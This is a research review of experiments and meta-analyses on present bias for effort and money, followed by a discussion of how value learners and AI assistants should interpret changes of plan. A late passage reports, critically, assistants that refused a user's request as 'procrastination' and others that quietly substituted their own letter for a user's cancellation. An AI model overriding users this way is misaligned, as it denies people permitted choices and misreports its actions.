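Difficult arithmetic can make discounting look hyperbolic, but it does not easily explain this result. The students faced the same dates and exchange rates both times, so confusion should have distorted both sets of answers similarly. Carelessness should have produced changes in both directions. Some changes probably were careless, since 29 percent of students had an estimated beta clearly above 1 for effort.

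It is harder to rule out that the students learned something new about how busy they were. Augenblick and colleagues argue that they can separate changes in how burdensome work is from present bias, because they observed choices at five exchange rates on each occasion. Those choices show how quickly work becomes more tiring as it piles up, but not whether an hour's work is more of a burden today than it will be next week, which is the difficulty Strack and Taubinsky identified.

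However, new information about their schedules could explain the average shift only if students were busier than they expected more often than they were freer. That could happen if people habitually expect next week to be quiet, in which case they would be misjudging their schedules without having any special dislike of effort today. The students also made their plans in the laboratory and revised them at home, and they may have been more conscientious with an experimenter in the room.

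### Work for wages

Researchers can express the cost of effort in money by paying people to work. In a 2019 experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various piece rates, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one. They always received the money after all the work was over. The estimated beta was between 0.81 and 0.84. Participants also predicted their own later choices, and the predictions implied a beta of 1.00 or 1.01, so people did not foresee that they would do less when the time came. Anastassia Fedyk estimated a similar beta, 0.82 to 0.86, in a 2024 experiment. Her participants expected other people to be present-biased but not themselves.

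Because these experiments always paid people later, researchers could not measure present bias for effort and money separately and had to assume that the two were equal. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption with an experiment over three consecutive days in which all the pay arrived on Day 3. On Day 2, people chose work to do immediately for pay the next day, while on Day 3 they did the work and received the pay on the same day.

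The table shows how this separates the two biases. It gives the value a person places on an 8-pence piece rate when she chooses, relative to the effort as she sees it then.

| Choice | Beta of 0.8 for both effort and money | Beta of 0.8 for effort only |
|---|---|---|
| On Day 1, about work on Day 2 | 8 | 10 |
| On Day 2, about work on Day 2 | 6.4 | 8 |
| On Day 3, about work on Day 3 | 8 | 8 |

In both columns, the person agrees to more work in advance than on the day. But only someone present-biased about money will work more on Day 3 than on Day 2 because the pay is now immediate.

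The researchers recruited 138 people online, of whom 115 completed the study. Participants assigned 14 percent more tasks to future days than to the current day, after adjustments for the wage and the time between work and payment. Immediate pay raised the number of tasks by about 1 percent, as present bias about money would, but the effect was not statistically significant. The estimates of beta were 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. The higher figure in each range comes from assuming that people do no ordinary discounting over three days, so the gap between effort and money is 0.25 to 0.30 either way. Unlike those in the two earlier experiments, these participants partly foresaw their own behaviour. Their predictions implied a beta for effort of 0.80 to 0.88.

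An unexpectedly busy day is a less convincing explanation here. Much of the evidence compares choices a person made on the same day about work today and work tomorrow, so she couldn't have learned anything new between them, though she might still have expected tomorrow to be quieter. The whole experiment also took place online, so a move from laboratory to home cannot be the cause.

The exact size of the effect is less reliable, because the estimates use only 80 of the 115 people. Cerrone and colleagues excluded some people with incomplete or unvarying answers, and those who most often broke one of three consistency rules. One rule is that people should not choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. Someone who often does so may be careless, but she may also want to get the work over with, which is the opposite of present bias. Excluding such people makes the remaining group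 look more present-biased about effort.

The experiment is also a weak test of present bias for money. Participants earned about 35 pence a day for their tasks, and "immediate" pay arrived on the evening of Day 3. In Nairobi, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that making people wait until evening removed most of the present bias for money. Because pay was immediate only on Day 3, boredom with the tasks by then could also have offset the attraction of same-day pay.

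### Snacks and cash in Guiyang

Cheung and colleagues found a stronger present bias for money than for food, the reverse of what we should see if using money as the reward hides a bias that people really have. They studied 697 students, aged about 16, at four high schools in the Chinese city of Guiyang. Each student picked a favourite from three healthy snacks (pecans, raisins and almonds) and another from three unhealthy ones (Skittles, M&M's and Lay's crisps). The students then divided amounts of each snack, and of cash, between a date one week away and another three weeks after that. In a typical choice, they could have 40 Skittles on the first date and 30 on the second, or 20 on the first and 50 on the second. A week later they made all the choices again, knowing that the first portion would arrive in an hour.

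| Reward | Beta, first method | Beta, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Healthy snacks | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy snacks | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The two columns come from the same choices. The first method compares the chosen division with the five other options, and the second treats it as a point on a continuous line. Both find present bias for all three rewards, but their estimates of its strength differ widely. When the first date was today, the typical student moved only about 4 percentage points more of her money and 2 points more of her snacks to it. The first method also implies that, when neither date was immediate, students valued rewards 8 to 12 percent more for each week of delay, which is odd enough to make the exact betas doubtful.

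Convenience does not explain the bias for money, because the students were at school anyway and research assistants handed over cash and snacks in identical opaque bags. Doubt about later delivery is a better candidate, because the students' average trust in the procedures was only 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A student who is unsure the assistants will return in three weeks has good reason to take more cash or snacks today. This would explain why money and food gave such similar results. But by the second session the assistants had already come back once, which should have made students more willing to wait.

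Most of these teenagers came from fairly poor families and may have spent cash about as soon as they got it. If so, offering them money was close to offering them consumption. The teenagers who were more present-biased about money also had lower grades and were more likely to drink alcohol, as expected if their answers reflected more than interest rates. Good students at Berkeley may be less present-biased, but that would not explain why they showed the bias for work.

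### Yen and numbers in Osaka

Comparisons between work and money usually also compare a loss with a gain, because the work is a burden and the money is a gain. Yamamoto, Shiba and Hanaki (2024), in *Outcome- and Sign-Dependent Time Preferences*, separated these two differences in an experiment with students at Osaka University. One group divided gains and losses of money between two dates a week apart. These students had first earned 2,000 yen by transcribing numbers, so that they would see any loss as coming out of their own money. The other group had signed an agreement to transcribe 2,000 numbers on each date, and divided reductions in and additions to that work between the dates. Everyone made their choices a week before the first date and again on that date. The analysis covers 165 students.

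The average choice hardly changed in any of the four conditions. The result for money is weak evidence, because students put nearly everything on whichever date gave them the larger total, as people do when they care only about interest. The result for work is more surprising. With 76 students in the group, the margin of error on the average change was about 5 percentage points either way. For additional work, the estimated shift was 2 points away from present bias. This rules out a shift towards present bias as large as the roughly 5 points in the first round at Berkeley, but not one as small as in the second round.

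Most students changed their minds about work, although the average hid this. Only 21 percent chose exactly as they had planned, compared with more than half of those who divided money. For extra tasks, 24 students put off more than they had planned and 36 put off less. Random error is not the main cause, because students who brought more relief forward also tended to put off more of the extra work, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two. Something about the day seems to have made each student more or less willing to work than expected. If students were busier than expected about as often as they were freer, the average would stay the same.

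Yamamoto and colleagues wonder whether Japanese students are unusually patient, but they cite a study in Japan that found about as much present bias for money as studies elsewhere. Participants may also have felt less tempted because any one choice was unlikely to count. *Temptation* supports that idea. Its estimate of 0.895 for choices with a 10 percent chance of counting is close to the estimate from Berkeley, where each choice made on the day had a 9 percent chance. But present bias was strong in Guiyang, where only one choice in 84 counted.

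### What the averages add

Meta-analyses combine many such estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, and the type of reward explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor. But researchers had been somewhat more likely to report present bias than its absence, and correcting for this narrowed the gap in present bias between money and other rewards.

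Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, included every method of measuring beta and found much lower values. They later extended the work to 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), published in Management Science. Their corrected estimates are 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857).

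| Estimate | Money | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, median of all estimates | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 2021, weighted average | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2021, corrected for selective reporting | 0.87 | no correction |
| 2025, corrected for selective reporting | 0.938 | 0.750 |

Beta is lower for other rewards than for money in every row where we can compare them. The figures are much less stable than this ordering. The average for money rose from 0.82 to 0.938 as the economists added studies and allowed for missing ones. The medians are well above the averages because a few very low estimates pull the averages down.

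The correction for selective reporting assumes that if researchers tend to leave out weak results, the small, imprecise studies that do appear will have unusually low betas. Cheung and colleagues saw this pattern for money but not for other rewards. In 2021, however, they had only 13 estimates for other rewards, including 6 for effort and 2 for food, and a test on so few can easily miss selective reporting. They also attributed nearly all the variation between studies of money to real differences in people and methods rather than to chance, so there may be no single true beta for money.

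The gap of 0.19 between the two corrected figures is too large an estimate for effort alone, because *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* finds that present bias is stronger for effort than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption. The meta-analysis also compares studies that differ in many other ways. Experiments that measured both kinds of bias disagree. The gap was about 0.10 in Berkeley and 0.25 to 0.30 in the three-day experiment, but it did not appear in Osaka. In Guiyang, which tested food instead of effort, bias was slightly stronger for money. A beta of 0.8 to 0.9 for effort, about 0.1 below the figure for money, fits most of this evidence. We can be fairly confident that people tend to put off work more than they had planned, but one more large experiment like the one in Osaka could shrink the estimated effect considerably.

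A person's choices about money also don't reliably predict whether she will put off work. The correlation between the betas for money and effort was −0.05 in Berkeley and 0.77 in the three-day experiment. The 0.77 may be partly an artifact, because someone who happened to do little work on Day 2 would look more present-biased about both effort and money. In Guiyang, the correlations between money and the two kinds of snack were roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

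## Which patterns a value learner should correct

When someone puts off a job she had planned to do, a value learner has to determine why she changed her mind and whether her plan or her later choice should count as what she wants. Evidence can help answer the first question, but the second would remain even if the learner knew exactly why she changed her mind. A designer who assumes a discount function and removes its effect answers both questions, often without noticing the second.

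### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Suppose a woman plans in January to wait for 110 dollars on 30 July, but takes 100 dollars on 2 July instead. The table gives three explanations. Each number is what a payment is worth to her when she chooses.

| Explanation | 100, in January | 110, in January | 100, in July | 110, in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.99 a week | 61.6 | 65.1 | 100 | 84.5 |
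| Risk: each payment separately has a 15 percent chance of never arriving | 85 | 93.5 | 100 | 93.5 |
| New information: she will owe a 20-dollar late fee unless she pays 100 dollars of rent that day | 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 |

In the second row, the 100 dollars is in front of her in July, so only the 110 is still at risk. In the third, she did not know in January that she would be short of rent. Her choices are the same in every row, but she needs different help in each. If she is present-biased, she may want someone to hold her to her plan. If she doubts the payment, a guarantee would be enough. If she is short of rent, she is right to take the money.

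*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) adds a fourth explanation, that a person's patience varies at random. In its example, someone takes 50 now over 100 later three times out of four, but always prefers the 100 when both rewards are delayed. He plans according to his average patience but chooses according to his patience on the day.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which specifies how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are. So a learner that considers every possible planner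 cannot learn anything about a person's values from her behaviour, even if it can predict everything she will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that she is perfectly rational and values each act she performs for its own sake. And if a sensible account of her values and biases fits her behaviour, an account that reverses all of them also fits and is almost as simple.

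Nobody takes these absurd explanations seriously, and people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually mean it when they say they regret something. Asking a person what she wants still requires a normative assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, but it is one that most people would accept.

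Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, so knowing whether she was studying the cards or Bob would help to tell her motives apart.

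How long people take to choose is another kind of evidence. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) compared estimates based on choices alone with estimates that also used response times. Adding response times raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 percent of the 100 decision-makers, so choices alone had made them look slightly too impatient. Response times may improve the estimate of how patient someone's choices are, but they do not show whether that person's impatience is a mistake.

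### What goes wrong when a learner assumes the wrong bias

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers from people's actions whether they discount hyperbolically, rather than assuming that they do. It considers simulated people who do not discount, people who discount hyperbolically but expect to keep their plans, and people who discount hyperbolically and foresee that they will not keep them. For each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, it calculates how likely the observed actions would be, then uses Bayes's rule to infer how probable that combination is. If someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way, one explanation it finds is that she values the cafe more, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

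The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 that a person who chose donuts twice and the cafe once prefers the cafe, but this probability rises if the designer assumes that people make fewer random errors. Evans and colleagues also showed these three outings to 50 people, who were almost evenly split, with 54 percent inferring a preference for the cafe (margin of error 7 points). Even if the learner and the human judges agreed closely, this would show only that they shared assumptions, because the simulated person has no real preference to discover.

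A learner can't infer an explanation that its designer left out of its model. Suppose a woman likes donuts and went to the cafe once to meet a friend. If the model doesn't include meeting friends, the learner may infer that she really wants the cafe and that the donuts were lapses. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar problem in the standard method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They point out that a doctor's decision can look like a mistake if the records omit something the doctor saw, and they calculate the smallest change to the records that would make the decision look optimal. If a small and plausible change is enough, a designer has reason to suspect missing information before assuming a bias.

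People who do not look far ahead can also seem impatient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that allows for people planning further ahead in some situations than in others. It was tested on 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a driving game. It predicted 65 percent of actions in the first game and 72 percent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard learner. This suggests that limited foresight is worth modelling, but better predictions do not prove that the inferred values are right, since many combinations of values and foresight predict the same actions.

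*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues showing that a learner that knows how a person is irrational can sometimes infer more from that person's choices than from a perfectly rational person's. Suppose someone with a beta of 0.5 does a chore that takes 10 units of effort now for a benefit later. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the benefit must be worth at least 20 to her, whereas for someone without present bias it need only be worth 10. But if the learner assumes a beta of 0.5 and the true value is 1, it will conclude that the benefit is worth at least 20 when it may be worth only 10.

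More data may not correct such an error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. In that setting, the learner roughly reproduces the mistake without making it much worse. This is somewhat reassuring if the mistake is small, but not if the learner confuses what someone enjoys with what tempts her against her own wishes.

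### What would reveal present bias in everyday choices

Economists who infer preferences from records of purchases or work have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine learning and explains that both fields need extra assumptions to choose among the many reward functions that fit the data. In one study it describes, researchers inferred what readers of serialized fiction wanted by assuming that stopping was worth exactly zero to them.

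*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) examines which assumptions would reveal beta and delta. Without assumptions about what a person enjoys, every pair of values fits every record of choices. Researchers therefore need something that changes a person's future prospects but not what she gets today. In the paper's example, a shopper is buying margarine. The price of a rival brand does not affect how much she enjoys the tub she buys today, but it helps to predict what that brand will cost later. This matters to her if she knows that she gets attached to whichever brand she buys. How much her purchases respond to the rival's price shows how much weight she gives to the future.

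Researchers need at least three periods of data to estimate beta and delta separately. With only two, they can estimate only the product. A product of 0.72 could mean a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.9, or the reverse. A reward two periods away would have a weight of 0.648 in the first case and 0.576 in the second, so a third period can distinguish them. Abbring and colleagues find that even with enough periods, estimates of the product are precise but separate estimates of beta and delta are poor, because the two have such similar effects. Their method also assumes that people foresee their own present bias, but many participants in the work experiments did not.

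They suggest looking instead for preference reversals and for people who pay to restrict their later choices. Both need careful interpretation, since new information can cause a reversal and some gym members signed contracts for opposite goals. A learner that can ask questions has an advantage over one that has only purchase records, because it can ask a person both in advance and on the day how much she would need to be paid to do the same task.

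Knowing someone's exact discount function is not enough to work out what she should do without it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that her choices generally leave too much uncertainty about her values, however many a learner observes. They give the example of a woman who can join a gym and then either exercise or go home. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit one step after exercising. She weights rewards zero, one and two steps away by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home.

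A second woman with very different tastes could behave in exactly the same way. She enjoys joining, which she values at 1, but dislikes exercising, which she values at −1 and which brings her no later benefit. The first woman's discounted values are also 1 and −1. Without discounting, the first woman should join and exercise, for a total of 13, while the second should join and go home. To correct the first woman's impatience, a learner needs evidence beyond these choices that she benefits from exercise.

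### Whose judgement should count

Suppose the learner knows that a woman has a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.99 a week, and that she is not mistaken about anything. She still disagrees with herself about the July payments. Many economists who use the beta-delta model set beta to 1 when they judge what is best for her. The 110 dollars is then worth 105.7 dollars on 2 July, so she should wait. They can defend this long-run view by pointing out that she would have agreed with it on every day before 2 July.

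Counting days is a weak argument, though, because on all those days waiting didn't require her to give up anything immediate. Regret is weak evidence for the same reason. Someone who skipped a hard task yesterday may wish she had done it, but she no longer has to face the effort. She also didn't face the effort when she planned the task, so her plan and her regret are not independent evidence for doing it.

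Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in 2009. One option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. In this example, the woman always prefers 100 dollars on 2 July to less than about 104 dollars four weeks later, and she always prefers to wait for more than about 130. Between those amounts her choice depends on when someone asks, so the standard does not rank the options. An analyst may disregard some of her choices, but only with evidence other than the choices themselves, such as signs that she misread the question. The standard keeps the analyst from favoring some of her choices without a reason, but the stronger her present bias, the wider the range of payments it leaves unranked. With a beta of 0.9, that range would end at about 116 dollars instead of 130.

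Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. They argue that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices often assume that each person has an inner rational self whose consistent preferences are hidden by mistakes. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such a self. Someone may want cake when it is at the front of a display and fruit when it is not, and even perfect reasoning need not tell her which she really prefers. If they are right, a learner can sometimes remove every mistake and still find no single underlying preference. The objection has less force when an answer is wrong whatever the person wants, as when someone misjudges how much of a payment will remain after repeated reductions.

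A value learner could also reasonably side with the person at the moment she acts. She is the one who has to do the work, and she often knows more than she did when she planned, as a first-time mother does once labour begins. Correcting her would also hold her to exponential discounting, a standard people do not generally apply to themselves. This argument is strongest when she has learned something since she planned, but people also put work off when they have learned nothing new.

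Neither a person's planning self nor her acting self has a general right to overrule the other. It seems best for a value learner to correct a choice only when it has evidence of a mistake that the person would acknowledge, and otherwise to ask her.

### How to treat each pattern

The table applies this rule to six causes of apparent impatience.

| Pattern | Test that reveals it | Treatment | Disputed? |
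|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about risk | Ask how likely the later payment is, then guarantee it and ask again | Keep the preference, and correct the belief if it is false | Partly: people may overreact to small risks |
| Need for cash | Compare answers in weeks with and without urgent bills | Keep it while the need lasts | No |
| Interval error | Ask about a period as a whole and in parts, and set a similar problem without a wait | Correct the arithmetic, then ask again | Partly: its share of the pattern is uncertain |
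| Wording effect | Ask the same question with dates and delays, or dollars and percentages | Ask the person, showing both versions | Yes: she may have no settled preference |
| Pooled curve | Estimate each person's discounting separately, with and without a front-end delay | Correct the model, not the person | No |
| Immediate pull over effort | Compare the pay she wants for the same work in advance and on the day, and how hard she expects it to be | Ask the person | Yes: her plan and her later choice conflict |

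Someone who takes 100 dollars now because she doubts a later payment may care about next month as much as anyone. If the learner has good evidence that the payment is safe, it can tell her so and see whether she changes her mind. Cofone makes a similar distinction about privacy. Protective default settings may help people who give away their data because they are tempted, but people who do it because they cannot tell what will happen to the data need clearer information and the right to change their minds later.

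The difficult case is someone who knows that the risk is 4 percent but acts as though it were much higher. Many people, but not all, would call this a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A value learner can show her how the risk affects the average payment, but it should let her decide how much she minds the risk.

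A need for cash is easier to deal with, because it is a good reason to take money early. A value learner would be wrong to treat one bad week as a lasting trait and use it to advise someone about her pension. She may be short of money because she overspent last month, and that may be worth raising with her, but this week's rent is just as urgent.

A value learner has the most reason to correct interval errors, since people make them even when no time passes. The learner still can't tell from the answers alone whether the high rate over short waits or the low rate over long ones is right, and applying either rate to every wait would be arbitrary. It can show the person what each answer implies in dollars, compare that with what a bank pays, and ask again. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring present bias by adding a front-end delay to both payments rather than by fitting beta to the shape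 of the whole curve. This is sound advice for a value learner too, although doubts about payment and a need for cash still affect the results.

When the wording of a question changes someone's answer, neither answer is automatically the mistake. Someone who is patient when a delay is given as "17 October" and impatient when it is given as "six months" may settle on one answer once she sees that they are the same day. If she doesn't, the learner should record a range of acceptable trade-offs instead of choosing the wording that suits its designer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection is strongest in this case, because there may be no more precise preference to discover.

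When a discount curve looks hyperbolic just because it pools people with different discount rates, the only mistake is the researcher's or the learner's. A learner often has too few choices from a new user to estimate her discounting well, but it can start with a range of rates found among other users and narrow that range as she makes more choices.

The most disputed pattern in the table is the pull of avoiding effort today. The learner should correct it on the long-run view, but a defender of the present self would leave it alone. About four in ten of the Berkeley students preferred the choices they would make on the day to those they had made in advance, so a single rule for everyone would go against what many of them asked for.

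The timing of the question also matters, because a person will tend to favour her plan if asked a week ahead and favour putting the work off if asked as it begins. It is fairer to ask at both times, and better still to ask after she has done the work a few times and knows what it is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods which allow for human error assume that a person's behaviour stays the same over time. Such a method could mistake a beginner's poor planning for present bias and keep correcting it after she has learned to plan better. If her answers still conflict, the value learner should leave the choice to her, since holding her to a plan she had good reason to drop could do real harm.

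## What happens when an AI assistant misreads the pattern

Nina and Omar have each asked an AI assistant to move 200 dollars into savings on the first of every month. Their employer adds 10 percent, so each transfer becomes 220 dollars. On 1 July, after six transfers, both tell the assistant to cancel the next one. Nina wants to buy concert tickets. Omar's car has broken down, and without the 200 dollars he will have to pay for the repair with a loan that costs him 60 dollars. The assistant's records include neither reason and are identical for both.

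Suppose Nina has a beta of 0.8, and ignore ordinary discounting. In June she preferred saving, but on 1 July the 220 dollars is worth only 176 to her, less than the 200 the tickets are worth. On the long-run view, she loses 20 dollars by cancelling. Omar loses 40 dollars if he doesn't cancel, because he will have 220 dollars in savings and a 260-dollar bill.

| What the assistant does | Nina, who is tempted | Omar, who needs the cash |
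|---|---|---|
| Reminds them of the plan and the employer's 20 dollars | No change, unless she had forgotten | A moment's annoyance |
| Points out that skipping every month for a year would forfeit 240 dollars | Gains 20 dollars if she sees July as a precedent | Loses 40 dollars if the figure persuades him |
| Refuses to cancel | Gains 20 dollars | Loses 40 dollars |

The reminder does little for Nina because she already knows what she is giving up. The yearly figure can work for the reason Ainslie gave. If she believes she will make the same choice every month, a year of saving is worth 0.8 × 12 × 220 = 2,112 dollars to her now, and a year of spending is worth 200 + 0.8 × 11 × 200 = 1,960. But Omar is skipping one month, so the 240 dollars is irrelevant to his decision.

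### When binding pays

Let p be the chance that a user who cancels is acting on a true bias, g the gain from binding a biased user, and l the loss from binding an unbiased one. The assistant should bind only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l,

which means that p must exceed l/(g + l). With a gain of 20 dollars and a loss of 40, p must be above two-thirds. At 60 percent, the assistant would expect to gain 12 dollars and lose 16.

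The rule assumes that the long-run view should prevail. On 1 July, Nina judges that keeping the transfer would leave her 24 dollars worse off, so anyone who sides with her at that moment would never bind her to it.

An assistant might try to estimate p from a user's answers to a money questionnaire. Suppose an emergency like Omar's comes up one month in five. In every other month, the user values spending the 200 dollars at anywhere from 120 to 220 dollars, with all values equally likely, and she cancels if that value is more than beta × 220. If the assistant assumes a lower beta, it will attribute more cancellations to temptation and expect to gain more by preventing them.

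Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, estimated beta twice from the same answers. They first fitted the ordinary beta-delta model, then allowed for people drifting towards a default answer, about half of the later payment, when unsure. The table applies their estimates to the example.

| Source of the estimate | Beta | p | Expected gain from binding | Expected loss from binding |
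|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, doubt ignored | 0.77 | 67 percent | 16.93 dollars | 13.23 dollars |
| Money, doubt included | 0.86 | 55 percent | 8.50 dollars | 17.92 dollars |
| Food vouchers, doubt ignored | 0.89 | 49 percent | 5.95 dollars | 20.33 dollars |
| Food vouchers, doubt included | 0.95 | 31 percent | 1.68 dollars | 27.78 dollars |

Binding is the better choice only in the first row. An assistant that mistook uncertain answers for present bias would lock in everyone's savings, even though a more careful analysis of the same answers would show that it shouldn't.

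The questionnaire is also least reliable for the people whom binding would hurt most. If Omar answered it in the week his car broke down, he would probably give impatient answers, as households in Mali did when they had urgent expenses. The assistant would then be more confident that he was biased just when he most needed the money.

### Who follows advice to be patient

An assistant could recommend patience without binding the user to it. Enke and Graeber tested this kind of advice with 153 people, who chose between a food delivery voucher for that day and one for a date between a week and two months later. They then told participants that a few academic economists recommended the later voucher in every choice, that the right choice depended on their own preferences, and that they could revise their answers. Of the participants, 34 percent did so, almost all towards more patience. People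 who had reported any doubt about their first answers were 16 percentage points more likely to revise them than people who had reported none, an increase of 80 percent that Enke and Graeber summarize as "twice as likely".

This may show people accepting help. Over a few weeks, even mild impatience implies an absurdly high annual discount rate, and someone who suspects she has miscalculated has good reason to listen to an economist. But the economists knew nothing about the participants and gave everyone the same advice, including anyone who had no food in the house that evening. Enke and Graeber call following such advice a "double-edged sword", since it may prevent a mistake or lead people away from what they want. Because the advice always favoured patience, the experiment can't show whether unsure people would have followed the opposite advice just as readily.

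*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then randomly gave each one either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. Of these employees, 81 percent revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had received. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reasons for the advice were not what persuaded people to follow it.

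AI advice may have less influence when real money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 people, participants decided how to split a possible 97-pound prize between themselves and charity. Talking it over with a language model or another person did not change how they split it, although they preferred the model's advice.

A user's agreement is poor evidence that the advice was right. Omar, unsure how to weigh a loan against his savings, follows the advice and loses 40 dollars, while Nina may know what she wants and ignore it. Agreement is also poor evidence of present bias, since doubt about an answer is not associated with a larger front-end delay effect.

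### Assistants that hold people to their plans

No study seems to have tested this misreading directly. To test it, researchers would have to give some people a temptation and others a good reason to drop the same plan, then compare how an assistant responded to each group. The closest evidence comes from assistants that detect when people depart from a plan but not why.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that asks what a user intends to do, checks her screen every two seconds and nudges her if she strays. Twenty-two people tried it during a three-week study. They spent an estimated 10 percent of their time off task, compared with 17 percent when a simple reminder stayed on the screen. A language model made these estimates, so they may share the assistant's mistakes. Users marked 31 percent of the judgments they commented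 on as wrong, and their main complaint was the interruptions. The assistant accepts any stated intention, including rest, and then treats work messages as the distraction. But if a user changes her mind for a good reason, it treats her as distracted until she tells it about the change.

A user can easily dismiss a nudge, but an assistant can also change the effect of her decision. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that give a user's past more authority than her current instruction. In one public report that Yang collected, a user asked for one more image and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. It inferred a bias from a record of behaviour alone, though such reports can't show how often this happens.

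Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people in which some assistants resisted an instruction to cancel and others wrote a letter that only suspended the arrangement. Fewer people finished the task when the assistant openly resisted, but the letters they did send carried out their decision. When the assistant substituted its own letter, 75 percent of people sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. A quiet substitution could be worse for Omar than a refusal, because he might not discover that the transfer had gone through until the garage asked for payment.

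Even an assistant with no power over a plan can make it harder to drop. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or without support. Among the 323 people in the analysis, those with the coach reported more progress after two weeks than those without support (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale). The questionnaire group's score of 3.34 was not significantly different from the coach group's. The coach mainly added a feeling of having to answer to someone. That could help Nina, but it could also make Omar reluctant to admit that he was dropping his plan. The effect may depend on the design, since *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots improved people's goals and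 plans but not their commitment to them.

### How language models weigh sooner against later

An assistant may favour the patient choice before it has learned anything about the user. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026) had about 1,000 Americans write requests for advice on saving and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. The advice would give most people a useful cushion of savings. But a standard economic model reproduces the advice only with a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which gives well-being ten years from now about 40 percent more weight than well-being today. Two other models gave similar results.

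The advice was also poor in emergencies. When simulated people lost their jobs, it had them cut spending about as sharply as their income fell, even when they had enough savings to avoid this. But when a request mentioned hardship, the recommended saving rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Describing the person's finances and asking for a lifetime plan lowered the discount factor to 0.99 and reduced the spending cuts after a job loss. So Omar might get much better advice by writing "my car has broken down" than by writing "cancel my transfer".

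When models choose for themselves, the results depend heavily on the question:

- Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, found that seven models had higher betas and deltas than people in almost all of 53 countries. Several had a delta above 1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a beta of 1.13.
- *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and that hyperbolas fitted larger models better than smaller ones.
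- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not even vary in an orderly way with the delay and the reward for waiting.

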